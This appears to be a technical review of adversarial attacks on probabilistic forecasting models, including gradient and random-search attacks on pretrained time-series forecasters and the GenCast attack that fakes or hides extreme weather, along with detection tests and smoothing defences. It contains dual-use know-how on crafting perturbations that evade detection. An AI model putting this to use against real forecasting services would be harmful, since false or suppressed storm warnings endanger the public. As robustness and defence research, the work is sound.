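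Sampling each future token and rounding the input are both discrete steps, and each blocks the gradient. The score function handles the sampling, because the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens vary smoothly with what the network receives. But the network receives tokens, which don't respond to a very small change in the input, so the gradient with respect to δ is still zero apart from the effect of the scale s. An attack that relies on the score function alone will be weak, even if it is implemented correctly.

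The rounding is a poor defence. With 4,000 bins and an average reading of 1 kilowatt, the bins are 0.0075 kilowatts apart, so a change of 0.1 kilowatts crosses about 13 of them. To obtain a gradient, the attacker can replace the step function with a smooth one during the search. Since the network represents each token as a vector, a reading between two bin centres can use a weighted average of their vectors. A straight-through estimator is simpler, since it rounds when computing the forecast but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacked models that convert images into tokens in this way. In nearly all cases, its attacks were strongest when their loss compared the values before rounding. Discrete tokens therefore don't rule out gradient attacks, although this result doesn't show that the method works on Chronos.

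The program multiplies the sampled values by s at the end, so a uniform percentage change to the input changes the forecast by the same percentage, as in the electricity forecaster that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked. The gradient should include this effect.

For the output tokens, the Gumbel-softmax relaxation is an alternative to the score function. It starts from an exact way of drawing a token. The program draws a uniform random number uᵢ for each token, computes gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and picks the token with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ, where pᵢ is its probability. The relaxation replaces this choice with a set of weights:

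vᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The sampled value becomes the average of the bin centres under these weights, which is differentiable. At a low temperature τ, nearly all the weight falls on one token, as in real sampling. At a higher temperature, the weights spread out and the gradient becomes steadier but biased.

Suppose there are only two tokens, worth 1 and 3 kilowatts, with equal probability. The gradient of the expected value with respect to the probability of the 3-kilowatt token is again 2.

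| Method | Average gradient | Standard error with 50 futures |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.67 |
| Score function, baseline 2 | 2 | 0 |

The score-function estimator is exact here only because the example is symmetric. With thousands of tokens and many steps, it will be noisy too. The relaxation adds further bias when outputs are fed back as inputs, because the network then receives a blend such as 2 kilowatts, which the real forecaster would never sample in this example. A straight-through version feeds back the real token and uses the blend only for the gradient. This keeps the sampled futures realistic, but the gradient is still biased.

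### Searching without gradients

Zhang and colleagues considered gradient attacks impractical for Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which both work with bins, so they used a random search called SimBA. At each step, SimBA picks a direction, such as a change to one reading or a short wave spread over several. It moves the input slightly in that direction if this helps the attack, and in the opposite direction if not. Adding waves localised in time worked better than changing single readings. ZOO, which estimates a gradient from queries, was the weakest attack in the study, perhaps because its limit of 500 queries allows only two to four estimates of the full gradient for 128 input values.

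Sampling noise makes every comparison in such a search less reliable. Suppose a good step raises the expected statistic by 0.01, the statistic has a standard deviation of 0.3, and each forecast uses 100 independent futures. The search will then pick the right direction only 59% of the time. Using the same random numbers for both forecasts helps. For tokens, the program should keep the bins in order of value and choose the first bin whose cumulative probability exceeds the uniform random number. A small change in the probabilities will then usually move the draw no further than a neighbouring bin.

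### Tests of pretrained forecasters

Of the six models Zhang and colleagues tested, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS output distributions, while TimesFM, TimeMoE and UniTS output point forecasts. The table shows the increase in absolute error relative to the clean error, averaged over several budgets, so a value of 1 means the error doubled. The ranges cover eight datasets.

| Model | Output | Gradient attack | SimBA |
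|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | Point | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | Point | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | Point | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | Distribution | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | Distribution | Not run | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | Distribution | Not run | 0.52 to 2.50 |

Chronos looks fairly robust, but it was tested only with SimBA, a random search. On Moirai, the only model that predicts a distribution and was tested with both attacks, SimBA did less than half as much damage on average as the gradient attack. Chronos might therefore look less robust under an attack that handled its tokens properly. On TimeMoE, SimBA did more damage than the gradient attack on all eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's internal switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradients, so the low damage from the gradient attack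 is weak evidence of robustness.

SimBA also did poorly at steering Chronos toward half or twice its original forecast. On average, the attacked forecasts ended up further from the target than the clean ones. The same attack moved TabPFN-TS's forecasts 69% of the way to the halved target and 48% of the way to the doubled one.

As written, the study's limit on each change is a multiple of the input's variance, which isn't in the same units as the input. Converting readings from kilowatts to watts multiplies the readings by 1,000 but the permitted change by 1,000,000. Using the standard deviation would avoid this problem. The study found that lengthening the input from 128 to 512 values raised the error under a gradient attack more than sevenfold, but the attacker could change half of the values in each case, and so four times as many in the longer input.

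For all six models, the attack's loss compares a single forecast with a reference sequence. Zhang and colleagues computed the CRPS of the attacked forecasts afterwards and found a similar ranking, but they did not optimise the attack to change the forecast distribution. A perturbation that widened the distribution without moving its centre would not have improved the attack's objective.

The same limitation applies to related tests. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) attacked forecasters built on language models, without gradients or knowledge of the true future, and tried to turn their output into a random walk. The attack targeted the predicted sequence, not the probability of any event. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasters under simulated data faults and scored them by squared error. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the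 more accurate on clean data but had the three largest increases in error, in both relative and absolute terms. The paper suggests that pretrained models depend on the data following regular patterns and fail when a fault breaks those patterns. No attacker optimised the faults, so the results don't rank the models by resistance to attack.

None of these tests measures how far an attacker could shift a chosen statistic of the forecast distribution, such as the probability that Chronos or Moirai assigns to a demand peak. Moirai is easier to test first because it accepts gradient attacks. A tester would change the attack's objective from the error of the single forecast to the distance between the chosen statistic and its target value, and estimate that statistic from the model's output distribution at each step.

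## Testing diffusion forecasters: the GenCast study

A diffusion forecaster is differentiable from the noise draws to the finished forecast, but the computation between them is so long that an attacker can hardly use the gradients. Imgrund and colleagues found a shortcut and tried it on GenCast, Google's weather model. They released the work in April 2025 and published it that October at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. The attack produced false forecasts of near-hurricane winds and torrential rain. It is less clear how small the changes to the input were, because the paper's stated limit on them can be read as either of two values that differ by a factor of 28.

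### How GenCast makes a forecast

GenCast represents the weather as 84 numbers at each point of a global grid. Six are surface quantities, such as the temperature 2 metres above the ground, and the other 78 are six atmospheric quantities at each of 13 pressure levels. The one-degree grid used in the attack has 65,160 points, so a single weather state contains about 5.5 million numbers. The model takes two states 12 hours apart and generates the next one (*GenCast*).

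1. The program fills the grid with random noise of standard deviation 80, on a scale where the usual 12-hour change in each quantity has a standard deviation of 1.
2. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy grid, the two known states and the noise level, and estimates the noise-free change.
3. The program uses this estimate to move the grid to a slightly lower noise level, then repeats the procedure. There are 20 such steps, and each except the last calls the network twice, which makes 39 calls. (Imgrund and colleagues count 40 steps.) At the higher noise levels, the program also mixes in some fresh noise.
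4. It adds the finished change to the latest known state. Precipitation is an exception, because the network predicts the 12-hour total directly.
5. The new state becomes the latest known one, and the loop starts again with new noise. A 15-day forecast needs 30 rounds.

An attacker has to differentiate through a chain of denoiser calls. The training code never does this, because the developers trained the denoiser one call at a time on recorded weather.

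### Why the exact gradient costs so much

A two-day forecast takes 4 × 39 = 156 calls to the network in sequence, and backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every call. At one degree, the main part of the network has 16 layers with 512 numbers at each of about 10,000 points, so storing only the output of each layer takes about 52 gigabytes. The full memory requirement is several times larger, and each graphics card in the study has 48 gigabytes.

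Keeping only the grid between calls and recomputing the rest saves memory but doesn't reduce the time. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) later ran a one-step version of the attack and measured 14.1 seconds for 100 forward and 100 backward calls. At that speed, 50 search steps through all 156 calls would take at least 18 minutes, compared with about one minute for the shortcut. The GenCast study's 1,500 combinations of place, variable and budget would take almost three weeks instead of a day. A tester could still compute the exact gradient for a few inputs to see how well the shortcut matches it. Imgrund and colleagues don't report such a check.

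Earlier attacks on diffusion models used a cruder shortcut. They picked one noise level at random, started from noise at that level and removed it all in a single call. An example with one number shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the change over the next 12 hours is normal with mean m and standard deviation 1. For a noisy value z at noise level σ, the best possible denoiser returns

D(z) = (z + σ²m)/(1 + σ²)

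A sample from the full model is m + η, so its gradient with respect to m is 1. The gradient of the single call is σ²/(1 + σ²), which is almost 1 at σ = 80, 0.5 at σ = 1 and 0.0009 at σ = 0.03. At low noise levels, the denoiser receives what looks like an almost finished state, so the recorded weather has little influence on its output. If the attacker draws noise levels with the same spacing that GenCast uses, 31% are below 1. The size of the gradient varies by a factor of up to 1,000 between search steps for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

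### The approximation

Imgrund and colleagues draw several noise levels instead of one:

1. Divide GenCast's noise levels into n consecutive intervals and draw one level from each.
2. Start from noise at the highest of these levels.
3. Denoise to the next level, and continue until the noise level is zero.
4. Feed the resulting state back and repeat for the next 12 hours.

They use n = 2, so one level lies between 80 and about 4.5 and the other between 4.5 and 0.03. This takes two calls per state, or eight for a two-day forecast. In the one-number example, a simple rule for moving from level σ₀ to level σ₁ is

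z₁ = D(z₀) + (σ₁/σ₀)(z₀ − D(z₀))

With this rule and one more call to remove the remaining noise, the gradient lies between 0.87 and 1, whichever two levels the program draws. The call at the high level brings in the recorded weather, and the call at the low level mostly preserves it.

The example is favourable because the forecast is normally distributed. When a storm may turn either left or right, the first call returns roughly the average of the two outcomes, and one more call can't fully separate them. The search then works on a blurrier forecast than the user will see, so it matters that the final evaluation uses the full model.

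### The search

The attacker defines a loss by choosing a region and a quantity within it. One example takes the grid points around London and uses

loss = −min √(u² + v²)

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds and the minimum is over the chosen points. Lowering this loss raises the weakest wind in the area. Because the loss is the statistic itself and not its squared distance from a target, drawing a single future per search step doesn't introduce the bias that affects squared losses.

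The search adds a perturbation to both input states and updates it 50 times. At each step, the program runs the approximate forecast with fresh noise and backpropagates the loss. Momentum then averages the gradient over the noise draws of several steps. The step size starts at 2ε and falls along a cosine curve to about ε/50. After each update, the program enforces the budget separately for each variable v:

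Π(δ) = (δ − μᵥ) · min(ε, σᵥ)/σᵥ

where μᵥ and σᵥ are the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation over the grid. The perturbation therefore can't warm or cool the whole planet, and its spread stays within ε.

The printed algorithm's momentum correction is worth checking before reimplementing the search. Momentum starts at zero, which makes the early steps too short. The usual correction divides the step by 1 − βⁱ, where β is the momentum constant and i is the step number. The printed algorithm instead divides by (1 − β)ⁱ, which at β = 0.9 would multiply the tenth step by ten billion.

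### False extremes in 100 cities

Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 1,000 most populous urban centres and a date in 2022 for each. They tried to raise wind speed, temperature or precipitation there two days after the perturbed state. They measured the effect by running five members of the full GenCast ensemble and taking the median. The percentages in the lower rows come from 200 of the 1,500 combinations.

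| | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise at the full budget | 30.7 m/s | 24.6 °C | 221 mm |
| Budget needed for an extreme, on average | 0.08% | 0.08% | Below 0.05% |
| Effect without momentum and falling steps | 89% of the full attack | 93% | 54% |
| Effect with a single noise level | 59% | 72% | 34% |
| Effect without either improvement | 56% | 63% | 18% |

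Imgrund and colleagues describe the 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) rise in wind speed as a 12-hour average, but GenCast predicts wind speed at a single moment and accumulates only precipitation over 12 hours.

Their threshold for an extreme is stricter than they suggest. They describe extremes as the top 1% of measurements at each location, but they compute the largest departure from normal in each year, take the 99th percentile of those yearly maxima, and average it over the globe. At a typical location, a departure that large should occur about once a century. For precipitation, Ueyama and colleagues used the same method and obtained a threshold of 0.06668, or about 67 mm, since the dataset's unit is metres. The full-budget attack exceeds this threshold more than threefold.

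The median of five members moves only if at least three of them do, so the effect isn't confined to a few unlucky noise draws. But five members are too few to measure how the attack changes the probability of a rare event, and a service that issues warnings at a 20% chance would react before the median moved. GenCast's developers also run it with 50 members and start each from a slightly different state to reflect uncertainty about the current weather. Imgrund and colleagues don't mention varying the starting states in their setup. These variations probably wouldn't cancel the attack, because they are random and the perturbation is not, but a tester should include them if the user does.

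The study also lacks a comparison with random noise of the same size. A test on FourCastNet, a weather model that makes a single forecast without sampling, suggests that such noise would do limited harm. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), zero-mean noise distorted fine structures but mostly preserved large ones, whereas biased perturbations often made the forecast diverge. Imgrund and colleagues force the perturbation's mean to zero, so they exclude biased perturbations, which may be especially harmful.

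Attacks on places further from the equator needed more noise on average, though all stayed below the limit. The paper says this is probably because the grid has the same number of points at every latitude, so a grid cell at 60 degrees covers half the area of one at the equator. Altering the same area there means changing twice as many points, which adds more to the total noise because every point counts equally.

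### The older attacks and the ablation

Imgrund and colleagues compared their method with two earlier attacks, both based on a single noise level. AdvDM perturbs images so that diffusion models can't imitate an artist's style. DP-Attacker targets robot-control diffusion models, which, like forecasters, generate a sequence of outputs. Neither attack reached the threshold for extreme wind or precipitation within the full budget, and only DP-Attacker reached the temperature threshold. The new attack's lead widened as the budget grew.

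The ablation in the table shows that using several noise levels contributes more than the improved steps for all three quantities. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that the interplay between the two is essential, but their figures look more like two separate effects. For precipitation, 54% of the effect remains without the improved steps and 34% without the several noise levels. If the two act separately, multiplying these percentages should predict the effect without both. This gives 18%, the figure they measured. The same calculation gives 53% for wind and 67% for temperature, close to the measured 56% and 63%.

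A single noise level probably works worst for precipitation because of how GenCast builds each state. For wind and temperature, GenCast adds the predicted change to the previous state, so part of the gradient bypasses the denoiser. For precipitation, the last step has no such bypass, so a low noise level cuts off most of the gradient.

The ablation doesn't cover n = 3 or higher, so more noise levels might produce a stronger attack.

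### Hiding real storms and heat

In three further tests, Imgrund and colleagues tried to make GenCast miss events it had forecast correctly. They perturbed the state two and a half days before each event's peak, again at the full budget.

Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. Under adversarial attack, GenCast predicted no rain in the target region. In the forecast's intermediate states, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before landfall, which a forecaster might believe.

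The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave targeted only the eastern part, but the extreme temperatures also disappeared from neighbouring areas. The altered forecast showed only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any meteorologist would question in a heat-wave summer. It was this cold because the attack's loss function was set to minimise temperature. A target of, say, 24 °C would have hidden the heat wave and made the change less conspicuous.

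For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the loss combined lower wind at the real landfall site with higher wind at another. The centre of low pressure moved with the wind, and the predicted track no longer reached New Orleans. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) also aims to change a cyclone's predicted track, but does so by altering a finished forecast before another program extracts the track from it. It also requires that the false track have no conspicuous zigzags.

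The evidence consists of maps of three individual cases, so it shows that hiding an event is possible but not how often it works. GenCast's training data, from 1979 to 2018, also includes 2005 and 2006.

### What a budget of 0.25% means

Imgrund and colleagues base the budget on an attacker who controls one satellite. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses about 100 satellites in its weather analysis, so each accounts on average for roughly 1% of the observation error. To stay well below that, they limit the "increase in noise" to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the difference between a short forecast from earlier data and the finished estimate of the current weather. They measure this error with GenCast's own 12-hour forecasts.

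The limit could apply to the perturbation itself or to the total noise after adding the perturbation. Independent errors add by their variances, so a rise of 0.25% in the total standard deviation requires

√(σ_b² + ε²) = 1.0025σ_b

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the background error. This gives ε = σ_b√(1.0025² − 1), or about 7.1% of σ_b.

| What is 0.25% of the background error | Spread of the perturbation | Rise in total spread |
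|---|---|---|
| The perturbation's own standard deviation | 0.25% | 0.0003% |
| The rise in the total standard deviation | 7.1% | 0.25% |

If the background error in temperature is 1 °C, the perturbation has a spread of 0.0025 °C in the first row and 0.07 °C in the second.

The paper contains support for both values, but the perturbation's spread at the full budget was most likely 7.1% of the background error. The paper defines ε as the standard deviation of the added noise and writes ε ≤ 0.25% for the historical events, which supports 0.25%. But its plots label the budget as an increase in noise, and its detection test adds the variances as above, which supports 7.1%. The detection rates are the best evidence for the higher value. The test detected 3.07% of the attacks on wind and 0.20% of those on precipitation. If the perturbation's own spread were 0.08% of the background error, it would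 raise the total variance by less than one part in a million, and no test on 5.5 million values could distinguish that from the smaller perturbation for precipitation. The calculation that gives 7.1% for the full budget also implies that extremes in wind and temperature needed a spread of about 4%, and extremes in precipitation no more than about 3%.

Ueyama and colleagues report that the original code uses ε = 0.07 in normalised units. This agrees with the 7.1% figure if the unit is the background error. But GenCast normalises its inputs by the overall spread of each quantity, which is much larger than the error of a 12-hour forecast. If the code uses that spread as its unit, the perturbations were even larger. Anyone repeating the attack should report the size of the perturbations in degrees and metres per second.

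According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. This figure refers to the rise in noise, not the number of values altered. The projection limits the spread of each variable over the whole grid but does not require most values to stay unchanged.

In an idealised case, one satellite could plausibly cause this much noise. Suppose 100 satellites have independent errors of equal size and contribute equally to the estimate, so that each supplies 1% of the error variance. Raising the total standard deviation by 0.25% raises the variance by 0.5%, which is half of one satellite's share. The attacker would therefore have to raise that satellite's own error variance by half, which raises its standard deviation by 22%. An operator who checks each satellite separately would be looking for this larger rise. If the satellite's normal error level is known, a few hundred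 independent readings would usually reveal it.

### The detection test

Imgrund and colleagues instead tested for the attack in the combined grid, using a chi-square test that compares the total variance of the errors with its expected value and raises an alarm if the excess is too large to be due to chance. For each attack, they used the smallest perturbation that produced an extreme, extending the results beyond the full budget where necessary.

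| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | Over 99.99% detected | 99.92% | Over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The test assumes that the natural errors are normal and unbiased, with a constant variance that the defender knows exactly. Imgrund and colleagues present this as the best case for the defender, and in those respects it is. But they don't report the false-alarm rate or the number of values in the test, and the result depends heavily on both.

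The false-alarm rate on clean states must have been at most 0.20%, because the detection rate was 0.20% and a test for excess variance raises an alarm at least as often under attack as without one. The next table shows the detection rates that other choices would give under the same assumptions. "One variable" means that variable's 65,160 values on the grid, and "all" means the 5.5 million values of one state.

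| False-alarm rate | Noise up 0.08%, one variable | Noise up 0.08%, all | Noise up 0.25%, one variable | Noise up 0.25%, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 33% | 1.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 63% | 8% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 9% | 84% | 23% | Almost 100% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an ideal defender who used every value would therefore detect most of the attacks that just reach an extreme and practically all of those that add 30.7 m/s of wind. Real defenders are far from ideal, because nobody knows the error variance to within 0.1% and because errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so the 5.5 million values contain much less information than independent values would. Imgrund and colleagues raise the problem of the unknown variance themselves, and it supports their pessimism about this test better than the detection rates do.

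The test also uses only the size of the perturbation. Imgrund and colleagues note that checking for physical inconsistencies might work better, because the search doesn't enforce the physical relations between variables.

### From the grid to a forecasting service

The attack needs the model's weights. Without them, an attacker could only watch a weather service's forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries, a small number for a black-box attack, would take 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could train a copy of the model on past forecasts and attack that, but this would also be slow, because the weather determines the inputs.

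Imgrund and colleagues perturb the finished grid, whereas an attacker controls raw observations. Data assimilation produces the grid by combining observations from many sources with the previous forecast. They argue that their limits on the perturbation's size make up for skipping this step, but even a small perturbation may form a pattern that no set of false readings from one satellite could produce. They expect weather models to include assimilation in the network soon, which would let an attacker compute gradients for individual observations.

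The attacker also has to know in advance the states it will perturb. It can predict them from earlier states, but none of the experiments measures how much weaker the attack becomes when that prediction is slightly wrong.

A false storm must also keep appearing as forecasts are updated with new data. For an event two days away, GenCast's 12-hour steps allow new forecasts 36, 24 and 12 hours ahead. Consecutive forecasts share one of their two input states, so the attacker can't choose each perturbation independently. Later perturbations also have less time to grow, and the experiments don't test these shorter lead times. But assimilation carries traces of earlier false data forward, so Imgrund and colleagues think several smaller perturbations might add up. They began a disclosure process with GenCast's developers, and the published paper reports no reply.

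### Perturbations that look like weather

Ueyama and colleagues study a different problem with the same mathematics. They look for small changes to the atmosphere that would reduce extreme rain, as a step towards weather control, and so need perturbations that could occur in nature. Their method lets GenCast generate the perturbed state:

1. Start generating the state 12 hours ahead in the usual way.
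2. At each denoising step except the last, use the two-level approximation to predict the rain in a target region another 12 hours later.
3. Shift the denoised estimate against the gradient of that rain, multiplied by a constant λ.
4. Subtract the state that GenCast would have generated without these shifts. The difference is the perturbation.

The GenCast study tested the method on 219 extreme rain events from 2022, alongside a version of the attack by Imgrund and colleagues. Both methods could change only temperature and wind, and only in one state. The study also fed the perturbations to GraphCast, a weather model of a different design, to see whether they work beyond GenCast. The table shows the share of rain removed from the target region and the average change in rain elsewhere.

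| Method | Removed, GenCast | Change elsewhere, GenCast | Removed, GraphCast | Change elsewhere, GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, ε = 0.07 | 95% | 0.435 mm | 48% | 0.029 mm |
| Guided, λ = 5,000 | 72% | 0.008 mm | 43% | 0.027 mm |
| Guided, λ = 10,000 | 85% | 0.010 mm | 56% | 0.029 mm |

The unguided attack removed more rain from GenCast's forecasts than the stronger guided version, but changed them about 40 times as much elsewhere in the world. In several cases, the rain vanished, whereas guidance moved some of it to neighbouring areas. The unguided attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, while the guided changes were concentrated in the lower and middle layers, where heavy rain mainly forms.

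The GraphCast results only partly support Ueyama and colleagues' conclusion that the attack exploits flaws peculiar to GenCast. The attack kept half of its effect on GraphCast, so much of what it exploits is either common to both models or real physics. But its side effects almost disappeared on GraphCast, which suggests that they were mostly peculiar to GenCast. The comparison uses only one attack budget. Lowering ε until the attack removes 85% of the rain would show how much of the difference in side effects comes from the attack's strength alone.

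Guidance gives security testers a second way to attack. It has no fixed budget, but its perturbations were smaller than the original attack's at every λ tested, and it took 8.4 seconds per event instead of 14.1. Its perturbations might also pass a check for physical consistency that the original attack would fail. Ueyama and colleagues found that under the original attack, the denoiser's internal values moved sharply away from those for real weather in the last third of the denoising steps, while in guided runs they stayed closer. A defender could monitor the same quantity, though nobody has measured how often this would raise false alarms. Researchers have not yet run either kind of perturbation through a physics-based weather model, which would be the best test of whether the real atmosphere would respond the same way.

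### Ensemble models that need no denoising

Several newer weather models draw random numbers but skip the repeated denoising. Each ensemble member needs one pass through the network per time step, as *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) explains:

y⁽ᵏ⁾ = f(x, η⁽ᵏ⁾)

where η⁽ᵏ⁾ is the noise for member k. According to *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), AIFS-ENS feeds in separate noise at 40,320 points for each member and time step. Google's FGN uses a single vector of 32 random numbers that affects every part of the network, and combines four separately trained networks, as *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) describes. These models compete with GenCast on accuracy. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that its model, which also works in one pass, matched or slightly beat GenCast on 15 of 16 quantities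 at short lead times.

The formula already has the form the reparameterization estimator requires, so an attacker can differentiate the forecast exactly. FGN advances six hours at a time, so a two-day forecast takes eight network calls, as many as the approximate version of GenCast. To attack FGN, a tester would average the gradient over noise draws and all four networks, because a perturbation that works against one network may not work against the others.

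No attack on these models appears to have been published as of October 2026. A test could reuse the losses, the projection and the 100 cities from the GenCast study. If the attack failed, the tester could at least rule out a poor approximation of the denoising as the cause.

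## Checking a defence

A defence changes a forecaster or its training so that attacks do less damage. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and combines the resulting forecasts, which gives a mathematical guarantee. Adversarial training, which includes perturbed inputs in the training data, gives no guarantee. A test can overrate either defence if its attack handles randomness badly, because such an attack does little damage even to an undefended forecaster.

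### How smoothing works

Yoon and colleagues smooth a sampled forecaster without retraining it. For each future, the program adds a fresh random number to every value in the history, then samples one future from the result. Together, these futures form the smoothed forecast. Because the noisy history differs for each future, the program can no longer read the history once and reuse the hidden state. For 100 futures with 96 hours of history and a 24-hour horizon, the network runs 12,000 steps instead of 2,496.

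The algorithm that Liu and colleagues print returns the average of the sampled futures, although their guarantee applies to the full set. Averaging 20 independent futures shrinks the spread by a factor of about 4.5 and merges a left turn and a right turn into a path straight ahead. Before choosing a statistic, a tester should find out whether the user's version returns the full set or the average.

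### The guarantee for a single event

Take any event in the forecast, such as consumption above 3 kilowatts at hour 18. Let h(x) be the probability that the original forecaster gives this event for the history x. The smoothed forecaster gives it the probability

p(x) = E[h(x + sζ)]

where ζ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and s is the standard deviation of the added noise. The guarantee limits how fast p can change with x:

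1. In the direction of a unit vector u, the slope of p is (1/s) · E[h(x + sζ)(u·ζ)]. This comes from differentiating the density of the noise instead of the network, as the score-function estimator does with the density of a future.
2. The values of h lie between 0 and 1 and average p. Under these limits, the slope is largest if h is 1 where u·ζ is largest and 0 elsewhere. Since u·ζ is a standard normal number, the region with probability p is u·ζ ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p).
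3. In this worst case the expectation in step 1 is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. So the slope is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/s.
4. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) changes at the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which is at most 1/s. A perturbation of Euclidean norm ‖δ‖ therefore changes it by at most ‖δ‖/s.

Converting back to probabilities gives

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/s) ≤ p(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/s)

If p = 0.9 and ‖δ‖/s = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, and the probability stays between Φ(0.78) = 0.78 and Φ(1.78) = 0.96.

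| Probability without an attack | ‖δ‖/s = 0.5 | ‖δ‖/s = 1 | ‖δ‖/s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 0.24 to 0.9995 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.034 | 0.0004 to 0.092 | 0.00001 to 0.37 |

The bound holds for any network and any method of attack, and the event can involve the whole future, such as a price touching a given level on any of ten days. A user who sees only the attacked forecast can also use the bound to calculate the range in which the clean probability must lie.

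This defence requires a lot of noise. If an attacker changes each of 168 readings by 0.05 kilowatts, the norm ‖δ‖ is 0.65. To keep ‖δ‖/s at 0.5, the defender has to add noise of 1.3 kilowatts to every reading, which is 26 times the attacker's change.

In their experiments, Yoon et al. and Liu et al. both add noise in proportion to each reading, so the noise level depends on the input history. An attacker who raises a reading by 10% also raises its noise by 10%, but the proof assumes the same noise with and without the attack. Adding the noise to the logarithms of the readings would restore the guarantee for positive data. The general form of Yoon et al.'s result allows this change of scale, with the attacker's budget also measured on the logarithms.

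### Certificates for whole distributions

A certificate is a computed limit on the damage from any perturbation of a given size. The certificate of Yoon and colleagues limits the Wasserstein distance W1 at each future step, the distance on which their definition of robustness rests. If G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast for the step is at most r, then

W1/‖δ‖ ≤ (1/s) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

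in the limit of very small perturbations, provided that the integral stays bounded for histories close to x. For a normal forecast with standard deviation v, the integral equals v and the limit is v/s. With v = 0.3 kilowatts and s = 0.1, a perturbation of norm 0.05 moves the forecast by a W1 of at most about 0.15 kilowatts.

For perturbations of any size, W1 is provably at most C‖δ‖ if a single function with a finite integral bounds the tails of the forecast for every possible history. Keeping the forecast's mean and variance within fixed limits is enough. Unmodified DeepAR doesn't meet this condition, because it multiplies its forecast by the average of the history, so the forecast has no upper limit. Clipping the forecasts to between 0 and 10 kilowatts would fix that, but C would then be about 1,300 for 168 readings and s = 0.1. The bound would allow a perturbation of norm 0.05 to cause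 a W1 of 65 kilowatts, which is 6.5 times the whole range.

The bound for single events is better. If the smoothed forecast is normally distributed, it implies that every quantile stays within v‖δ‖/s of its original value, so W1 is at most v‖δ‖/s for perturbations of any size.

For several series, Liu and colleagues consider the probability that every series stays below its own chosen level. Their certificate limits the change in this probability, whatever the levels:

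|G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ √d · ‖δ‖/s

Here d is the number of series, r is the list of levels, and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean norm over all series and time steps. The certificate needs no assumption about tails and holds for any δ. But with ten series it is informative only when ‖δ‖/s is below 0.32, since no probability can change by more than 1. The published proof uses one noise value per series, though the noise has one for each series at each time step. The result still holds, because "all series below their levels" is a single event, so the earlier bound limits the change in its probability to 2Φ(‖δ‖/2s) − 1, whatever the number of series. At ‖δ‖/s = 0.5, this limit is 0.20, compared with 1.58 from the certificate.

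### What sampling adds to a certificate

All these limits refer to exact probabilities, but a program must estimate them from L sampled futures. If the event occurs in 90 of 100 futures, the 95% lower confidence bound on p is 0.836, which reduces the guaranteed minimum at ‖δ‖/s = 0.5 from 0.78 to 0.68. If it occurs in 9,000 of 10,000, the guaranteed minimum is 0.77.

A certificate for a whole distribution function has to allow for errors at every level at once. For a single series, 100 sampled futures estimate the function to within 0.14 with 95% confidence. At ‖δ‖/s = 0.1, the attack can change a probability by at most 0.04, so the sampling error is much larger.

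W1 is worse because no number of sampled futures can bound it unless the forecast's tails are limited. If a forecast gave 1,000 kilowatts a probability of 0.001, that value alone could add 1 kilowatt to W1, yet a sample of 100 futures would miss it about nine times in ten.

### Smoothing and noisy training on DeepAR

Yoon and colleagues also tested noise-augmented training, which adds noise to both the history and the future values that the network learns to predict. The training noise was 10% of each recorded value. The smoothing noise was 10% for electricity and 50% for the other data. The attack on a smoothed forecaster used 100 futures from that forecaster, so the search took the added noise into account. The table shows errors for the last forecast step, as a percentage of the recorded values.

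| Data | Budget ε | No defence | Smoothing | Noisy training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Electricity | 1.4 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Road traffic | 0 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 17.9 | 21.3 |
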